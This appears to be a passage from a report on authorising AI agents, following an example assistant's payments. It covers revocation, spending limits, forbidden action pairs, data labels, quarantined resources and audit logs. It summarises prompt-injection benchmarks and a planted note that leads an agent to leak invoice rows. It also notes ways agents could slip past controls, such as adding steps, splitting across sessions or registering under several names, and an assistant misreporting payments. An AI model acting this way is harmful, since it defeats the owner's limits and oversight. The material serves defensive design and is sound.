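An agent loses access only if every route to it used the revoked link. If the editing helper withdraws its request while both helpers are active, T(e) is empty, so nothing loses access. Without the checking helper, T(e) contains the reviewing agent and the table tool, so both lose access.

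Systems that handle withdrawals one at a time can still get this wrong. If both helpers withdraw their requests at the same moment, a system that checks each link separately against the original graph removes nobody, because the other link still counts as support for the reviewing agent. The system should remove both links first and then check which agents are still connected. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated sets of withdrawals, checking the links separately missed at least one agent that should have been removed.

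Each service needs proof that the calculation is right, because it may not have the whole graph. In VERA, the delegating organisation signs each link, and the recipient's organisation signs a complete list of the links that the recipient has accepted. A dishonest party therefore can't make an agent look cut off by hiding one of its links. Checking the proof for 1,000 agents took about 230 milliseconds. A service does this check when a revocation arrives, not on every call.

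Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. In 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another valid route, VERA always preserved the agent's access, whereas cancelling all permissions further down never did. Revocation limited to one organisation failed in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. VERA's perfect score means little because the researchers designed the workflows and used VERA's definition of the right answer. They also extracted 47 graphs from other people's LangGraph applications and found that 31 contained an agent or step with more than one incoming route, which is better evidence that the problem is common.

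VERA also has limits:

- It assumes that one valid route is enough. If Ana and the finance department must both approve, losing either one should end access, which requires a different formula.
- It treats each permission separately. Otherwise a reviewing agent that had lost the route for editing but kept the one for reading might appear to have both.
- It does not deliver the revocation. A service that has not received the news will continue to accept the agent.

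If someone has stolen the reviewing agent's key, Ana's employer would need to revoke the agent itself so that it does not keep its access through the other helper.

### Keeping Ana's total below 200 euros

Several actions can together break a limit even if each passes its own check and nobody has withdrawn a permission. Two payments of 150 euros each pass a limit of 200 euros per payment, but together they exceed Ana's total limit of 200 euros by 100 euros.

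A running total prevents this if the payment service also reserves money before it pays. Let S be the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for payments in progress, and a the new payment. The service accepts it only if

S + R + a ≤ 200,

and adds a to R in the same step. For the first payment, the sum is 0 + 0 + 150, so the service accepts it and R becomes 150. For the second, the sum is 0 + 150 + 150 = 300, so the service refuses.

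When the bank confirms a payment, the service moves the amount from R to S. If the payment fails, the service releases the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, the service has to keep the amount reserved, or a retry could exceed the limit.

The total must also cover Ana's whole grant, rather than a single session as in Dogwood. If two payment services cannot share a total, her employer can give each a budget of 100 euros. This keeps spending within 200 euros, but neither service can then pay for a 150-euro review.

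### Forbidden combinations in *Bounded Agents*

Other combinations do not involve sums. Reading a confidential file may be fine, and so may sending an email outside the company, but doing both could leak the file. *Bounded Agents* describes a gateway that keeps a history of the types of action an agent has taken in a session. The model cannot alter this history. An administrator writes a list, X, of pairs that must not occur in the same session. When the agent proposes an action of type t, the gateway refuses if

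some earlier type s in the session satisfies {s, t} ∈ X.

An agent might get around a ban on a pair of actions by adding a step, such as copying the file into a new document and then sending that document to a colleague. The gateway can therefore also forbid longer sequences of actions in a given order.

It also keeps six budgets, which cover the number of delegations in a chain, accumulated potential for damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, activity across domains, and computation. A sub-agent inherits its parent's usage, so if the assistant has used 30% of its damage budget, a helper starts with 30% already used. The permitted scope can also only shrink along the chain, so compromising an agent further down never gives an attacker more reach than compromising its parent.

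None of these budgets is measured in euros, and the design leaves the details of individual calls to other tools. A limit on irreversible effects could stop the second 150-euro payment, but it would also stop the second of two 90-euro payments, so Ana's employer would still need a spending total like the one above.

*Bounded Agents* proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The proof is short. By assumption, producing the outcome requires a pair of action types on the list. When the agent tries the second action of the pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. This depends on three assumptions:

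1. For every forbidden outcome, the list contains at least one pair that the outcome requires.
2. The gateway decides on one action at a time. If two sub-agents act simultaneously, each check might miss the other's action.
3. The list does not change during the session.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. It also causes a problem for Ana, whose task is to read company files and send a report outside. The gateway would block her task if that pair of actions were on the list. The design lets a declared task lift the restriction on a pair if it explicitly authorises both types of action. But the restriction then no longer protects her files during that session, so she has to rely on limits on which files the assistant may read and where it may send the report.

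On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When the researcher removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded 60.4% of the time even with the full list, because they involved no combination of actions.

In another test, on AgentDojo, the researcher inserted the attacker's calls directly to simulate a model under the attacker's control. No attempt to send data out succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar events. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task, and the other four used a pair missing from the list.

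The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks while under attack. The drop was 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some refused actions. Each AgentDojo setting needed its own list, and the tests used fixed attacks and 23 that the researcher designed. One of the 23 succeeded, as expected, because it was split across two sessions. The history starts empty in each session, so an agent can read the file in one and send it in the next.

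### Following the data

A history of action types shows that the assistant read one file and later sent another, but not whether the file it sent contained anything from the file it read. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing the label on to anything made from that data. The system checks the label whenever data is about to leave.

Suppose each label lists who may receive the data. If the assistant makes a new document z from the sources x₁, …, xₙ, the permitted recipients are

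r(z) = r(x₁) ∩ … ∩ r(xₙ).

If the client may receive the market figures but only Ana may receive the salary figures, a draft that uses both may go only to Ana. The mail service would refuse to send it to the client, even though the assistant is allowed to read both files and write to the client. This would stop a leak that the permission check and the task check could both miss.

The rule can also be too strict. If the draft contains only the average salary of 300 employees, Ana's employer may be happy for the client to see it, but the label still blocks it. Someone has to define a release rule, such as one that allows averages over at least 50 people. A mistake in that rule can let private data out.

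Language models make tracking harder, because anything in a model's working text may affect anything it writes. Once the assistant has read the salary file, a cautious system has to label all the assistant's later output as salary data. *Bounded Agents* describes tracking individual values as infeasible for such agents and presents its action types as a coarse substitute. CaMeL, a research system by Debenedetti and colleagues, instead separates the steps of the task from the data those steps handle.

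Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files were used to make others. In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The request to send this file looks harmless because the tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The monitor has a record of the file's sources, so it can detect that sending the file breaks the user's condition. If part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown", and the system blocked these cases too in the version they tested.

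The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). When it could block actions, the share of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks. These November 2026 results are promising, but the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and a company's real files may have much longer histories.

Labels also help with data that the assistant copied before losing access, as long as the copy stays in systems that enforce the label. Once the report reaches the client's mailbox, Ana's employer can no longer control where it goes.

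### Resources that an agent acquires

An agent can also gain authority during a task. When the assistant buys the review, the reviewing company might open an account for it and give it a key for uploading the draft. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to buy something does not settle whether the agent may use everything it receives.

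In one example, a task allows an agent to spend 20 dollars on one isolated computer that can only read data. The price, the order and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A payment check misses this because the problem is in what the provider delivered. A spending limit also fails when the resource is free, such as when an agent registers under four names and gets four free workers although the task allows only one.

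Zhu and Wang put an extra decision between delivery and use:

1. The agent proposes the purchase.
2. The system reserves whatever the purchase will consume, such as money.
3. It sends the order.
4. It puts the delivered resource in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
5. It finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do.
6. It activates the resource only if those powers fit the task, taking into account everything else the agent already has.

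The agent receives a reference to the provider's credential, never the credential itself, and the system checks again each time the agent uses it. This matters if the reviewing company refunds Ana's 150 euros, because the assistant may then be able to spend the money again and its upload key may still work. Someone has to cancel the key separately.

The reference implementation accepted all 20 safe test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with software containers, none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorisation. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the results mainly show that the software follows its rules.

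Reliable information from providers is the harder requirement. Zhu and Wang assume that the system can tell what a resource does, recognise the same account under different names, and intercept every use. If the system can't tell, it keeps the resource in quarantine. They audited five existing sources of such information, divided into 32 units, and found that no single unit supplied everything an activation decision needs.

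### What an audit record must hold

Suppose Ana's employer finds two payments to the reviewing company on its bank statement and wants to know who allowed the second. A log entry containing only "payment approved" is not enough to establish this.

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | The verified identities of Ana, the assistant and any agent between them |
| What did the agent ask for? | The tool, the payee, the amount and the other details of the call |
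| Why did the system allow it? | The decision, the version of the policy and the remaining budget at that moment |
| Who approved it? | The approver, the time, the expiry and the text on the screen |
| What changed later? | Retries, refunds and revocations, with their causes |
| Which entries belong together? | Timestamps and an identifier shared across the systems |

Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum that covers much of this, including the agent, the user, the action, the decision, any risk assessment that influenced it, and any revocation. Their list omits the amount, the policy version and the approver. Without the policy version, an auditor might test the payment against today's rules and wrongly conclude that the engine made a mistake.

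The access request profile links the steps of an approval. McGuinness recommends storing the original refusal's identifier with the approval, so an auditor can follow the refusal, the request, the manager's answer and the second evaluation in order.

The entries must come from the systems that carry out the actions, because the assistant's own summary might leave out the first payment or describe the second as a retry. Mission logs have this weakness for actions on the agent's own machine. *Bounded Agents* goes further by blocking any action that the gateway cannot record.

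Each entry in its log also contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. Removing the latest entries leaves no such trace, because no later entry contains their hashes. An employee could therefore delete the second payment undetected if it was the last entry. To guard against this, the company can regularly publish the latest hash where the employee cannot change it.

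A complete record contains a lot of private information, such as Ana's reasons for a request and the names of the people who approved it. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging an identifier or hash of each token instead of the token itself, and McGuinness recommends keeping approval records only as long as business, security and legal needs require. If the reviewing company deletes its records after 30 days, an auditor who arrives later can reconstruct only the employer's side of the order.
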